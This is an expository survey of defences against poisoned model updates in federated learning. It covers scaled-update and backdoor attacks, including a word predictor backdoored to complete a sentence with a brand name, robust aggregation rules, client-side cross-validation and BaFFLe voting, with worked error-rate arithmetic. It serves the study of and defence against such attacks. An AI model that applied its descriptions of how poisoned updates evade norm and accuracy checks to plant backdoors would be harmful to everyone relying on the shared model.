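# Peer checking of model updates in federated learning: detecting malicious participants and the cost to privacy

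## Federated learning, poisoned updates and the idea of peer checking

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data from many participants without collecting that data. Each participant trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends back only the resulting changes. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google proposed the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, since the photos and messages on a phone are useful for training but too private to collect. According to *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020), by 2020 Google was using federated learning to predict the next word on Android keyboards, the bank WeBank was using it to predict credit risk, and more than ten drug companies were using it in a joint project called MELLODDY.

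The participants are called clients, and a server coordinates them. Because the records stay with the clients, nobody else can inspect the data behind a contribution, and a malicious client can exploit this to sabotage the shared model. One response is peer checking, in which other clients judge the contributions using their own data or models.

### One training round

At the start of round $t$ the server holds the global model, which is a long list of numbers (the parameters) written $w_t$. The server picks some of the clients and sends them $w_t$. Client $k$ trains this model further on its own $n_k$ examples, arrives at a slightly different list of numbers $w_{t+1}^k$, and works out the difference $\delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$. That difference is the model update, and it is all the client sends back. The server then averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more examples,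 and adds the average to the global model:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\delta_k, \qquad n = \sum_k n_k$$

Both sums run over the clients taking part in that round. McMahan and colleagues called the rule Federated Averaging, or FedAvg. They wrote it as an average of the trained models, which gives the same result because the weights add up to one. Then the next round begins.

The formula does not use the sender's identity. McMahan and colleagues counted this as a privacy advantage because the server could receive updates without knowing their source and discard them after use. This anonymity also makes a harmful update hard to trace.

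Differences between clients' data also make every defence harder. One hospital treats children and another treats the elderly, and *FedVal* (Valadi, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of cars that collect data in cities and cars that collect it in the countryside. Such data is called non-IID because it is not independent and identically distributed (IID), as it would be if all the examples were shuffled and dealt out to the clients at random. Honest clients with non-IID data send updates that differ, so differences alone are weak evidence of sabotage.

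### What a malicious client can send

In data poisoning, a malicious client tampers with its training data and then trains exactly as instructed. The simplest version is label flipping, where the attacker keeps the images but changes their labels. In model poisoning, the client writes whatever numbers it likes into the update. Cao and colleagues pointed out that model poisoning can do anything data poisoning can, because an attacker can always compute the update that altered data would have produced and send that.

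Attackers also have different goals. Some want the model to make mistakes on all kinds of inputs, or never to converge. Others want a backdoor, which makes the model work normally except on inputs the attacker has chosen. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) describes image classifiers that handled ordinary pictures correctly but labelled unaltered photographs of green cars as birds, and word predictors that completed a particular sentence with a brand name the attacker chose.

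A plain average gives some protection against an attacker who merely trains on bad data, since the honest updates dilute the bad one. The protection disappears once the attacker multiplies. Take ten clients with equal amounts of data, so that each has a weight of one tenth, and follow a single parameter. Nine honest clients each propose to raise it by 0.2. The attacker wants to lower it by 1. If the attacker sends $-1$, the average is $(1.8 - 1)/10 = 0.08$, and the model still moves the way the honest clients wanted, only less far. If the attacker sends $-10$, the average is $(1.8 - 10)/10 = -0.82$. In general,

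$$\frac{1}{10}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{9}\delta_i + 10\,\delta_{\text{attacker}}\Big) = \delta_{\text{attacker}} + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{9}\delta_i$$

so the attacker gets its whole update, plus a small disturbance from everybody else. Late in training even the disturbance fades, because honest updates become small and tend to cancel out.

Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, ran this experiment with ten clients and a standard set of clothing images. One client tried to make the global model classify a particular sandal as a sneaker, and multiplied its update by ten. After the third round, the model classified the sandal as a sneaker with high confidence, and its accuracy on other images remained good. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used a factor of 100 in a federation of 100 clients. A single attack in one round raised the backdoor's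 success rate to almost 100%, after which it gradually declined. Data poisoning alone failed when tried in only one round. When attackers could return over many rounds, the scaled attack worked as well with 1% of the clients as data poisoning did with 20%.

The weakness is averaging itself. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) had already proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that under any weighted sum with fixed non-zero weights, one participant who knows the other updates can force any result it wants ("Byzantine" describes a participant that may behave arbitrarily). Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2020) observed in *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* that updates change little between rounds near the end of training, so an attacker can estimate the others' total from the previous round's model.

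It is less clear how likely anyone is to attack this way in practice. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) rates replacing the model in a single round as highly effective but less realistic than submitting backdoored updates over many rounds. The slower attack needs no special access, but with only one attacker, honest training may gradually overwrite the backdoor.

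### Why the server cannot simply test each update

An update ten times the normal size should be easy to spot. A server could also add each update to the global model separately, test the result on some examples, and discard any update that makes the model worse. Bhagoji and colleagues noted that standard federated learning includes neither check, and found that either one would have exposed their tenfold attack. They then changed the attacker's training goal to also reward good accuracy and a normal-looking update, and the new version evaded both checks in almost every round.

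A more basic problem with the accuracy check is that the server has no suitable test data. Federated learning is most useful where the clients' data are unlike anything the server could get elsewhere. McMahan and colleagues pointed out that people do not type messages on their phones in the style of Wikipedia, and that their snapshots do not look like typical photos on Flickr. A server that tested updates on such substitutes would give low scores to the clients whose data differ most from them, and those clients may be the ones whose updates would improve the model most. Bagdasaryan and colleagues concluded that to benefit from diverse data, a server has to accept some updates that look inaccurate and strange.

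Any check based on accuracy can miss a backdoor, even with good test data and no matter who runs it. A model that fails only on green cars, for example, will pass any test without green cars.

Clients' updates can leak information about their data, so some systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the combined update. A common way to build it is secure multi-party computation, a protocol that lets several parties compute a result from private inputs without learning anything except the result. Bagdasaryan and colleagues stressed that secure aggregation prevents the server from telling whether the combined update includes a malicious one or who sent it.

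Differential privacy alters the content of the updates to limit how much the result can depend on any one participant, usually by clipping each update to a maximum size and adding random noise. Clipping hinders an attacker who relies on multiplying an update by ten, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that it only partially weakened their attack and somewhat reduced the model's accuracy on its proper task. The noise makes honest updates more scattered, which, as Valadi and colleagues argued, raises the risk of mistaking an honest client for a malicious one.

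### What server-side defences assume

Most early defences kept the server in charge and replaced the plain average with something harder to push around. Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced in 2017, selects a single update and ignores the rest. Let $n$ be the number of clients and $f$ the largest number of malicious ones the server wants to withstand. The server gives update $i$ the score

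$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N(i)} \lVert \delta_i - \delta_j \rVert^2$$

where $N(i)$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates closest to it, and the update with the lowest score wins. The proof requires $2f + 2 < n$, so ten clients can withstand three attackers. It also requires the honest updates to be independent draws from one distribution, which amounts to assuming IID data.

The median and the trimmed mean, which *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) analysed, treat each parameter separately. The server either takes the middle of the values that the clients propose, or drops the $k$ largest and $k$ smallest and averages the rest. Both methods need an honest majority. In the example with ten clients, the median of nine values of 0.2 and one of $-10$ is 0.2, so the attack has no effect. This example makes the median look better than it is, because the nine honest clients agree exactly. If three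 of them serve people who type in Finnish and honestly propose 3, the median is still 0.2, so their proposals don't affect the parameter either.

Cao and colleagues took another route with FLTrust. The server collects a small clean dataset of its own, perhaps 100 examples, and in each round trains on it as if it were a client, which gives a reference update $\delta_0$. Every client then receives a trust score

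$$TS_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\langle \delta_i, \delta_0\rangle}{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\,\lVert\delta_0\rVert}\right)$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two updates. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and negative if they point in opposite directions. The server rescales all the updates to the length of $\delta_0$, so a client gains nothing by multiplying its update by ten, and then averages them, weighted by their scores. In tests on handwritten digits, when 60% of the clients were malicious and used an attack designed against FLTrust, the model's error rate was 0.04, the same as for plain averaging with no attack. An attack designed against Krum raised the error rate of a Krum-trained model from 0.10 to 0.90.

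Those impressive results depend on the server's small dataset being clean and reasonably similar to the clients' data. A company training a keyboard model can ask its employees to type examples, as Cao and colleagues suggested. It is less clear what a server should do about a disease that only two of its hospitals treat. FedVal also relies on examples at the server, as few as ten per class, and scores each update by how well the resulting model does on them.

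More recent work has been hard on the robust averages. *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025) holds that their guarantees fail under non-IID data, collusion or carefully crafted updates, and *GShield* (2025) likewise stresses how widely honest updates vary once data are non-IID. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025) has figures, from tests on clothing images under an attack crafted against Krum:

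| Rule | Accuracy, IID data | Accuracy, non-IID data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 59.4% | 56.0% |
| Krum | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Median | 79.8% | 75.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 89.5% | 86.0% |
| FLTrust | 90.8% | 88.5% |

Krum did far worse than no defence. With non-IID data, every rule lost roughly 2.5 to 4.5 points, which is less than the literature's warnings might suggest. The plain average, which rejects nobody, lost 3.4, so this table is poor evidence that the defences were rejecting honest clients, although the paper draws that conclusion more generally. The paper also proposes a rival method, which performed best. A targeted version of the attack on IID data is more worrying. It succeeded 8.4% of the time against the plain average, 39.6% against FLTrust and 97.8% against Krum.

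All of these rules also require access to each individual update. Researchers have built versions that work on encrypted updates, but sorting and comparing encrypted values takes a lot of computation, as Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026) explain in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*.

### Letting the clients judge

Together, the clients have the representative data that the server lacks. In peer checking, the server asks some clients to judge the updates that others have sent. Where there is no server, the clients organise this among themselves. The answers to three questions define any particular scheme.

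1. **What does the checker receive?** It might be one client's update, which makes a culprit easy to name and exposes that client the most. It might be the average of a small group of updates, as in client-side cross-validation, or the whole combined model, as in the scheme called BaFFLe, and then a bad verdict does not by itself identify anybody. SLVR uses cryptography to keep the updates hidden from the people checking them.
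2. **What does the checker measure?** Usually it runs a model on its own data and looks at the errors. It can also compare an update with the updates it already holds, which requires no test data but brings back the difficulty that honest updates disagree.
3. **How are the verdicts combined?** Checkers may vote, or rank the updates as the reviewers in FedReview do, or sit on committees that publish their evidence, as in PoCQ.

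The third question matters because a checker is also a client and may itself be malicious. A false accusation (some papers say bad-mouthing) is a dishonest report that a sound update is poisoned, and a false clearance is a dishonest report that a poisoned update is sound. Honest checkers also make mistakes, because their data are as unbalanced as other clients' data. A hospital with no child patients, for example, cannot reliably judge an update from a children's ward. These mistakes add to the effect of dishonest reports. If ten checkers decide by simple majority, four false accusations and two honest mistakes are enough to reject a sound update.

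Peer checking is easy to confuse with verifiable aggregation, in which clients check the server rather than each other. Verifiable aggregation addresses the risk that the server adds up the updates wrongly, leaves some out, or skips the defence it promised to run. In *Kick Bad Guys Out!* (Han, Buyukates and colleagues, 2023), the server screens the updates for anomalies and then issues a zero-knowledge proof, which lets clients verify cryptographically that the screening was done correctly without seeing the updates. Lesaignoux and colleagues do something similar for a rule that excludes outliers. In both designs, the server's rule decides which updates are suspicious, and the clients confirm only that the server followed it. A proof of correct addition can't detect poisoning, because a correctly computed average of nine honest updates and one poisoned one is still poisoned.

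### Counting the mistakes

Suppose a scheme examines 100 updates, 10 of them poisoned, with these results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Sound | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The false positive rate is the share of sound updates that the scheme wrongly flags, here 9 out of 90, or 10%. The false negative rate is the share of poisoned updates that it misses, here 2 out of 10, or 20%. Precision is the share of flagged updates that were poisoned, here 8 out of 17, or 47%. If a scheme flags whole rounds or whole clients, the rates count those instead of updates. A false accusation is a lie by one checker, and it leads to a false positive only if the scheme as a whole then flags the sound update. A good voting rule will prevent this in many cases.

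Precision depends heavily on how common attacks are. If both error rates stay the same but the 10 poisoned updates arrive among 1,000, the scheme still catches 8 but also flags 99 of the 990 sound ones, so precision drops to about 7%. Experimenters often make a tenth or more of their clients malicious, while Han and colleagues argue that real attacks are often rare, so precision measured in experiments may not hold in deployment. Definitions of precision also vary. Han and colleagues report a modified version that adds the number of poisoned updates to the denominator, so a perfect detector scores one half.

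## Client-side cross-validation: testing small groups of updates on other clients' data

*Shielding Collaborative Learning* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2019) describes an early version of peer checking called client-side cross-validation, in which updates are tested by the clients, who have the test data that the server lacks. "Collaborative learning" is the paper's term for federated learning. The method assumes a trusted server that sees every client's update and does all its calculations honestly. The attacker controls some share of the clients and wants to plant a backdoor.

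### Forming groups and choosing checkers

The most thorough test would send every update to every client. With 50 clients in a round, each would have to download 49 models, which Zhao and colleagues considered out of the question. Their server instead tests averages of small groups of updates, which they call sub-models. A round goes like this:

1. The server picks $K$ clients, which train and send in their updates as usual.
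2. The server shuffles the updates, divides them into $d$ groups of $u = K/d$, and averages each group into a sub-model.
3. It sends each sub-model to $e$ randomly chosen checkers. Nobody receives a sub-model that includes their own update, and nobody receives more than $m$ sub-models.
4. Each checker runs the sub-model on its own data and answers yes or no for each class: does the sub-model classify this class correctly?
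5. The server counts the reports against each sub-model, lowers the weight of the suspect ones, and combines them all into the new global model.

In the experiments, 50 of 100 clients took part in each round, in ten groups of five. Three checkers tested each group's sub-model, so each round required 30 downloads. These totaled 110 MB for the image classifier (3.67 MB each) and 190 MB for the digit classifier (6.34 MB each). Testing takes much less computation than training.

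Checkers answer only yes or no, so that each has one vote and a dishonest checker has limited influence. If they instead reported how many examples a sub-model got right, a malicious checker could claim an enormous number for a poisoned sub-model.

A checker should object to a sub-model if its accuracy is "much lower" than that of the current global model, but Zhao and colleagues don't say how much lower. They also don't explain how the server turns a list of answers about separate classes into a single report against the sub-model, though presumably one failed class is enough.

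### From reports to weights

Let $r$ be the number of checkers who report a sub-model. The server multiplies the sub-model by the coefficient

$$c = \max\left(-\frac{4v}{(e-2)^2}\,r^2 + \frac{8v}{(e-2)^2}\,r - \frac{4v}{(e-2)^2} + v,\ 0\right)$$

The terms with $4v$ and $8v$ are a square multiplied out, so this is the same as

$$c = \max\left(v\left(1 - \frac{4(r-1)^2}{(e-2)^2}\right),\ 0\right)$$

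Here $v$ is the weight that a sub-model keeps after one report. A single report may be an honest mistake, so it should reduce the weight, but not to zero. Further reports should reduce it by increasing amounts, until it reaches zero when half the checkers have reported the sub-model. With $v = 0.5$ and six checkers, the weight is 0.5 after one report, 0.375 after two and 0 after three.

At $r = 0$ the formula also gives 0.375, so a sub-model that nobody reported would count for less than one with a single report. The formula can therefore apply only once a sub-model has been reported, and an unreported sub-model presumably keeps its full weight of 1. With three checkers, the number used in the experiments, the steps are 0.5 and then 0. With two checkers the formula divides by zero, although one of the paper's worked examples has two checkers per class.

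The server then adds up the weighted sub-models and divides by $d$, whatever the weights. If it drops one sub-model out of ten, the other nine contribute the same amount as before, and the global model moves a little less that round. This only makes sense for averaged updates. If the server applied the coefficients to complete models, as the paper's notation suggests, every report would shrink all the parameters of the global model. The weights apply for one round only, and the scheme doesn't record which clients were in a suspect group or expel any of them.

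### When clients hold different classes

Random assignment works if all clients have similar data. With non-IID data, checkers may lack the classes they are supposed to judge, so Zhao and colleagues ask clients to declare which classes they hold. In each round, every client sends the server a list of ones and zeros, where a one means that it has enough examples of a class, for example more than 100 images of cars. For each sub-model, the server then assigns each class to $e$ clients that declared it. A client with several classes can check them all after one download.

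Under this rule, the rarest class determines the size of the groups. The server counts how many clients hold each class and creates as many sub-models as the smallest count. If 50 hospitals take part and only four have enough cases of some disease, the server creates four sub-models of twelve or thirteen updates each. The scheme needs several clients to hold each class, as Zhao and colleagues assume. If only one hospital had the disease, all 50 updates would go into a single sub-model, and the rule against checking one's own update would exclude the only hospital able to test that sub-model on the disease.

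The declarations also reduce privacy, since a hospital may not want the server to know which diseases it treats. Rieger, Krauß and colleagues (2022) listed this among the scheme's weaknesses in *CrowdGuard*. They described the scheme as reporting the number of examples per class, which slightly overstates the leak, because the declarations are only yes or no and reveal less than a count.

### How large should a group be?

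A failed test points to a group of clients, and most of them may be honest. Suppose that 5 of the 50 updates in a round are poisoned and the groups have five members. The chance that a given group contains at least one poisoned update is

$$1 - \binom{45}{5}\Big/\binom{50}{5} \approx 0.42$$

so on average about four of the ten groups are contaminated. They contain 21 updates, 16 of them from honest clients. Even if the checkers never made a mistake, the server would be throwing out more than a third of the honest updates, and precision, counted in clients, would be only 24%. With 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and groups of ten, about two thirds of the groups are contaminated and the server loses 57 of the 90 honest updates.

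This is a reason to use small groups. They also dilute a bad update less, because it changes the average of five updates more than the average of ten. But smaller groups protect privacy less, because a malicious checker can infer more about each update when a sub-model contains fewer of them. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between the detection rate and privacy.

The server adds differential-privacy noise to the sub-models before sending them out, to stop checkers from working out whether a particular client took part. Small groups also make this protection harder. Noise added to a sum of five updates changes their average ten times as much as the same noise added to a sum of 50, so the server must either accept a noisier sub-model or add less noise and protect contributors less. In the experiments, the noise caused no significant loss of accuracy as long as its variance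 stayed below 0.003. It is unclear how much privacy this provides, because Zhao and colleagues report no epsilon, the number that measures the strength of a differential-privacy guarantee. They also acknowledge that each update goes out twice, in a sub-model and in the global model, which doubles the privacy loss of a round. Rieger and colleagues add that the right amount of noise is hard to find, because too little leaves clients unprotected and too much distorts the predictions that the checkers are supposed to judge.

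Later work suggests that smaller groups don't always improve detection. *FLShield* (Kabir, Song and colleagues, 2023) also had clients test mixtures of updates, but built one mixture around each client. In one version, the client's own update makes up 25% of the mixture, and other updates, weighted by their similarity to it, make up the rest. The defence failed when the checkers tested individual updates without mixing. Kabir and colleagues attribute this to a model trained on one client's data performing poorly on other clients' data, which makes honest updates look bad too. If they are right, some averaging helps the checkers as well as the contributors.

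Another way to identify individuals is to let the groups overlap. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) borrows this idea from group testing, which finds a few infected people by testing pooled samples. Suppose clients 1, 2 and 4 form one group and clients 2, 3 and 5 another. If only the first group fails, client 2 is cleared because the second group passed, and clients 1 and 4 remain suspects. The server runs the tests itself, and secure aggregation lets it see only the total for each group.

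Overlap between groups also weakens privacy, because the server can subtract one group's total from another's. If one group consisted of clients 1, 2 and 3 and another of clients 1 and 2, the difference would be client 3's update. Xhemrishi and colleagues proved that the protection equals that of secure aggregation over $r$ clients, where $r$ is the smallest number of clients left in any combination of group totals that doesn't cancel out completely. (This is not the $r$ of the penalty formula.) In the example with five clients, $r$ is 3. The method also works only if some groups contain no malicious clients. If every group contains one, every test fails and the server flags every client.

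Rieger and colleagues have clients check individual models instead of groups. The checks run inside secure enclaves, which are sealed-off areas of a processor that even the machine's owner can't look into. The checker's data goes in and a verdict comes out, so the design doesn't need noise or averaging. However, every checker needs suitable hardware, and a malicious checker can still feed the enclave doctored data.

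### What the experiments found

Zhao and colleagues tested two kinds of attack on three public datasets. On MNIST (handwritten digits), the malicious clients relabelled every 1 as a 5. On KDDCup (records of network connections), they mislabelled 2% of the examples as normal traffic. On CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), they reused the backdoor of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, which makes the model classify green cars, cars with racing stripes and cars in front of a striped wall as birds. In the non-IID tests, each client received two blocks of data, each with a single label.

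Testing small groups limits attackers who multiply their updates. To take over the average of 50 clients, an attacker multiplies its update by 50. In a group of five, this is ten times too much, so the sub-model overshoots and fails on ordinary inputs as well, which any checker can detect. An attacker who multiplies by five instead produces a normal-looking sub-model but achieves only a tenth of the intended change in the global model. In the experiment, which used a factor of ten and varied the group size, the sub-model did well on both the proper task and the attacker's task only when the group had ten members.

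Another test varied the penalty applied to one successful attack among ten sub-models. At a weight of 0.75, the attack still worked. At 0.5, the weight after one report, its success rate fell to about 15%, and after two reports it fell to about 10%. This is why Zhao and colleagues set $v$ to 0.5. If this test used three checkers like the others, two reports would have reduced the weight to zero, and the remaining 10% would be mistakes the model makes even without an attack.

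These figures describe what happens after someone reports a poisoned sub-model. Zhao and colleagues don't give a false positive rate, false negative rate or precision, so we can't tell how often honest checkers notice an attack, or how often they object to a sound sub-model whose contributors merely have unusual data. The false positive rate matters most for non-IID data, the case for which Zhao and colleagues added the declarations.

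The scheme did badly in an independent test by Rieger and colleagues, who ran it for one round with 20 clients, nine of them malicious, on CIFAR-10 images divided so that the clients' data did not overlap. The attackers had trained their models to look inconspicuous. The backdoor worked 100% of the time, compared with 80% when there was no defence, and accuracy on ordinary images was almost the same in both cases (61.2% and 61.5%). The setting was harsh, and the paper promotes a competing method. When 45% of the clients are malicious, they don't need to scale up their updates, so the mechanism that exposes oversized updates has nothing to detect. But Zhao and colleagues had claimed to place no limit on the number of malicious clients.

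Rieger and colleagues, like Kabir and colleagues, attribute the weakness to the scheme's reliance on a drop in accuracy, which a careful attacker avoids. This is slightly unfair, because the checkers report on each class separately, and an attack that turns every 1 into a 5 should sharply reduce accuracy on the 1s. Even so, checking accuracy class by class may not be enough. Kabir and colleagues tried it within their own method, on CIFAR-10 with attackers who relabelled cars as trucks. The server accepted 26% of the malicious models, and the final global model recognised only 25% of cars. When the checkers reported the loss for each class instead, the server accepted none of the malicious models and the global model recognised 89% of cars.

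The loss for one example is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. Suppose an attack lowers this probability for a picture of a car from 0.9 to 0.6. "Car" is still the top answer, so accuracy stays the same, but the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.51. A change in the loss can therefore reveal an attack before the model makes any additional errors.

### When checkers lie

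Zhao and colleagues analysed only the risk of a poisoned sub-model passing the check. Their example has 100 clients in a round, ten of them malicious, and three checkers per sub-model. They calculated a 0.0003 chance that all three checkers of a poisoned sub-model are malicious, and called it negligible.

The figure is somewhat too low for that purpose, because the formula also multiplies by the chance that a sub-model contains a poisoned update. If a group of ten is known to contain one, nine malicious clients remain among the 90 possible checkers, and the probability that all three checkers are malicious is 0.0007. That is still small, but the attackers get many tries. Even at 0.0003 per sub-model, ten sub-models per round give a chance of about 0.3% per round, which grows to roughly 45% over 200 rounds. Since the scheme expels nobody, the attackers can keep sending full-strength updates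 until one is accepted.

False accusation is a bigger problem. With three checkers, two reports are enough to discard a sub-model. If 10% of clients are malicious and the server draws checkers at random, the chance that at least two of the three are malicious is

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

or 2.8%. The same approximation, which treats the three draws as independent, gives these chances for larger shares:

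| Malicious clients | All three checkers malicious: a poisoned sub-model can pass unreported | Two or three malicious: they can discard a sound sub-model | At least one malicious: they can at least halve a sound sub-model's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 2.8% | 27.1% |
| 20% | 0.8% | 10.4% | 48.8% |
| 30% | 2.7% | 21.6% | 65.7% |

If the malicious 10% of clients submit good updates and lie only as checkers, they get at least one of the ten sub-models discarded in about a quarter of rounds and reduce the other clients' weight by about 15% on average. If each honest checker also wrongly objects to one sound sub-model in ten, the chance that a given sound sub-model is discarded rises from 2.8% to 9.5%.

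With non-IID data, attackers can also improve their odds by lying about what data they hold, because nobody verifies what clients declare. Suppose five clients really have examples of a rare class and five malicious clients claim to have them. Half of the possible checkers for that class are malicious, and if three are chosen at random, at least two will be malicious about half the time.

Zhao and colleagues suggest combining their scheme with FoolsGold, a defence that identifies clients with suspiciously similar updates, so that the server can give those clients fewer checking tasks. This may help against attackers who send several copies of the same poisoned update. It would not catch a client that trains honestly but lies about other clients' updates, because that client's own updates would not be suspiciously similar to anyone else's.

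Zhang, Shu and Jia (2022) addressed the problem of false reports in *Optimized Client-side Detection of Model Poisoning Attacks in Federated learning* by adding group testing to client-side detection. They reported that their version remained effective against backdoors when 20% of clients were malicious on CIFAR-10 and 25% on MNIST.

Kabir and colleagues have checkers report the change in loss for every class and every model they test, instead of casting a yes-or-no vote. Honest checkers sent very similar numbers even when their data differed. Half of each client's data came from one favourite class, yet the average distance between reports was 0.0128 for clients with different favourites and 0.0126 for clients with the same one. The server can therefore discard reports that stand out. In a test with 40% malicious clients, whose checkers altered their numbers as little as they could while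 still helping the poisoned models, the server caught every poisoned update and wrongly rejected 13% of the sound ones. Without the filter for unusual reports, it caught only 10% of the poisoned updates. A yes-or-no vote limits how much one dishonest checker can change the result, but gives the server very little information for detecting false reports.

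## BaFFLe: clients vote on the combined model

Client-side cross-validation needs a server that sees every client's update, so it cannot run under ordinary secure aggregation. *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020, revised 2021) proposed a scheme without this requirement. The server first combines the updates, then asks randomly chosen clients to test the new global model on their own data and vote on whether to keep it. If enough of them object, the server returns to the previous model.

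The voters see only global models, so the vote doesn't expose any client's individual update. The drawback is that the server can reject a poisoned round but can't identify who poisoned it.

### How a round works

Each round involves contributors, who train the model, and voters, who judge the result. The experiments used ten of each. The server sends every voter the new global model and the last $\ell + 1$ accepted models, where $\ell$ is the length of the history (usually 20). Each voter runs all these models on its own data and returns 1 if the new one looks suspicious and 0 if it looks sound. The server rejects the new model if at least $q$ of the $m$ voters return 1, where $q$ is called the quorum. The server can count voters who never answer as accepting the model.

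The same clients can both contribute and vote, which saves downloads. Andreina and colleagues note that choosing contributors and voters separately may give an attacker fewer opportunities.

The design relies on two features of federated learning. Training is gradual, so the voters always have earlier models to compare the new one with. The clients also hold data that the attacker has never seen, so the attacker can't easily predict how a poisoned model will perform on it.

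### Detecting an attack without identifying the attacker

When the voters reject a model, any of the ten contributors could be responsible. Andreina and colleagues saw no way to stop clients from submitting poisoned updates without inspecting each one, which would compromise privacy. They therefore chose the easier goal of detecting a backdoor once it has entered the global model, so that the honest participants can react.

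This protects the model but leaves the attacker in the federation. Suppose one of 100 clients is malicious and the server picks ten contributors at random each round. The attacker takes part in one round in ten on average. Even if the voters catch every attack, each attack wastes the work of nine honest contributors, and the attacker can try again the next time it is chosen. If ten clients are malicious and attack whenever they are chosen, the server has to discard about two thirds of its rounds, so attackers can obstruct training without casting any dishonest votes.

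The server could narrow down the suspects by checking which clients took part in the rejected rounds, because secure aggregation hides the updates but usually not the list of participants. If one client poisoned three rejected rounds, the chance that a given honest client contributed to all three is $(9/99)^3$, or about 1 in 1,300. The expected number of such clients among the 99 honest ones is 0.07, so the attacker will usually be the only suspect left. Andreina and colleagues don't propose this check, and it becomes less reliable when there are several attackers or when some of the rounds were rejected by mistake.

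The server can identify malicious clients under secure aggregation, but it needs more information than one vote on one combined model provides. In FedGT, the group-testing method of Xhemrishi and colleagues, the server gets this information from the totals of overlapping groups.

### What each voter tests

A voter looks for sudden changes in the mistakes that the model makes on each class. For every class $y$, the voter calculates two error rates. The source error is the share of images of class $y$ that the model gets wrong. The target error is the share of the images labelled $y$ by the model that really belong to another class. The voter then subtracts the new model's error from the old model's:

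$$v^s_y = \text{err}^s_y(\text{old}) - \text{err}^s_y(\text{new}), \qquad v^t_y = \text{err}^t_y(\text{old}) - \text{err}^t_y(\text{new})$$

For example, a voter might have ten pictures of cars and ten of birds. The old model labels all the birds correctly but labels one car as a truck. The new model makes the same mistake and also labels three other cars as birds. The source error for cars rises from 10% to 40%, so $v^s_{\text{car}} = -0.3$. Three of the 13 pictures the new model labels as birds are cars, so the target error for birds rises from 0 to 23%, and $v^t_{\text{bird}} = -0.23$.

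With ten classes, each pair of successive models gives 20 such numbers, which the voter treats as the coordinates of a point. A history of 21 accepted models gives 20 points, and comparing the new model with the last accepted one gives another. If the new point lies far from the others, the update changed the model's mistakes in an unusual way.

To decide how far is too far, the voter uses a standard measure called the local outlier factor, which compares how crowded the surroundings of a point are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are. Roughly,

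$$\text{outlier factor} \approx \frac{\text{typical distance from the point to its nearest neighbours}}{\text{typical distance from those neighbours to their own}}$$

A factor near 1 means the new point is about as far from its neighbours as they are from theirs. If the new point lies 0.06 from its neighbours while they lie 0.02 from theirs, the factor is about 3. With a history of 20, the calculation uses the ten nearest neighbours.

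The comparison is relative because some voters' measurements are noisier than others'. Andreina and colleagues split the test data between the server and the clients, which for CIFAR-10 left each client with roughly 100 images, or about ten per class. One more mistake then changes a class's error rate by about ten percentage points. A jump that large would be suspicious for a voter with thousands of images, but it is common for a voter with ten per class, whose earlier points will be similarly scattered.

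The voter also calculates outlier factors for the most recent accepted updates (five when the history is 20) and uses their average as the threshold. It votes to reject if the new update's factor is higher. This threshold is low, because the factors of ordinary updates vary around their average and some will exceed it. A single voter is therefore likely to raise many false alarms, which the quorum has to filter out.

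The test also does not distinguish good changes from bad ones. An honest update that suddenly fixes many mistakes produces an unusual point, as a backdoor does. Andreina and colleagues therefore advise starting the defence once the model has settled, because early updates change it so much that the voters would reject sound ones and delay training.

### Choosing the quorum

The quorum has to guard against both false accusations and false clearances. Suppose $t$ of the $m$ voters are malicious. To stop them from rejecting a sound model by themselves, the quorum has to be larger than $t$. To let the honest voters reject a poisoned model by themselves, it can be at most $m - t$:

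$$t < q \le m - t$$

With ten voters, any quorum from 4 to 7 works if three of them lie, but no quorum works if five lie. The scheme therefore needs an honest majority among the voters.

This version assumes that every honest voter notices the attack. Let $\rho$ be the share of honest voters who misjudge a poisoned model (Andreina and colleagues also use the symbol in a second sense). The condition becomes

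$$t < q \le (1-\rho)(m-t)$$

With three liars and $\rho = 0.4$, the quorum must be more than 3 and at most $0.6 \times 7 = 4.2$, so it must be 4. With $\rho = 0.5$, the upper limit drops to 3.5, and no whole number satisfies both conditions. A group of ten voters with three liars can therefore tolerate three honest voters missing the attack, but not four.

Even this assumes that honest voters never object to a sound model. With $q = 4$ and three liars, a single honest mistake is enough to reject one. When the server ran the same test by itself in the CIFAR-10 experiments, it raised false alarms in 11 to 19% of sound rounds. Suppose each of the seven honest voters does so 15% of the time, independently of the others:

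| Quorum | Honest voters who must notice an attack | Chance of rejecting a sound model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 of 7 | 68% |
| 5 | 5 of 7 | 28% |
| 6 | 6 of 7 | 7% |
| 7 | 7 of 7 | 1% |

If three voters always lie, the server must either lose a large share of its sound rounds or require nearly all the honest voters to agree. The real figures could be better or worse, because the voters all judge the same model and their mistakes may be correlated.

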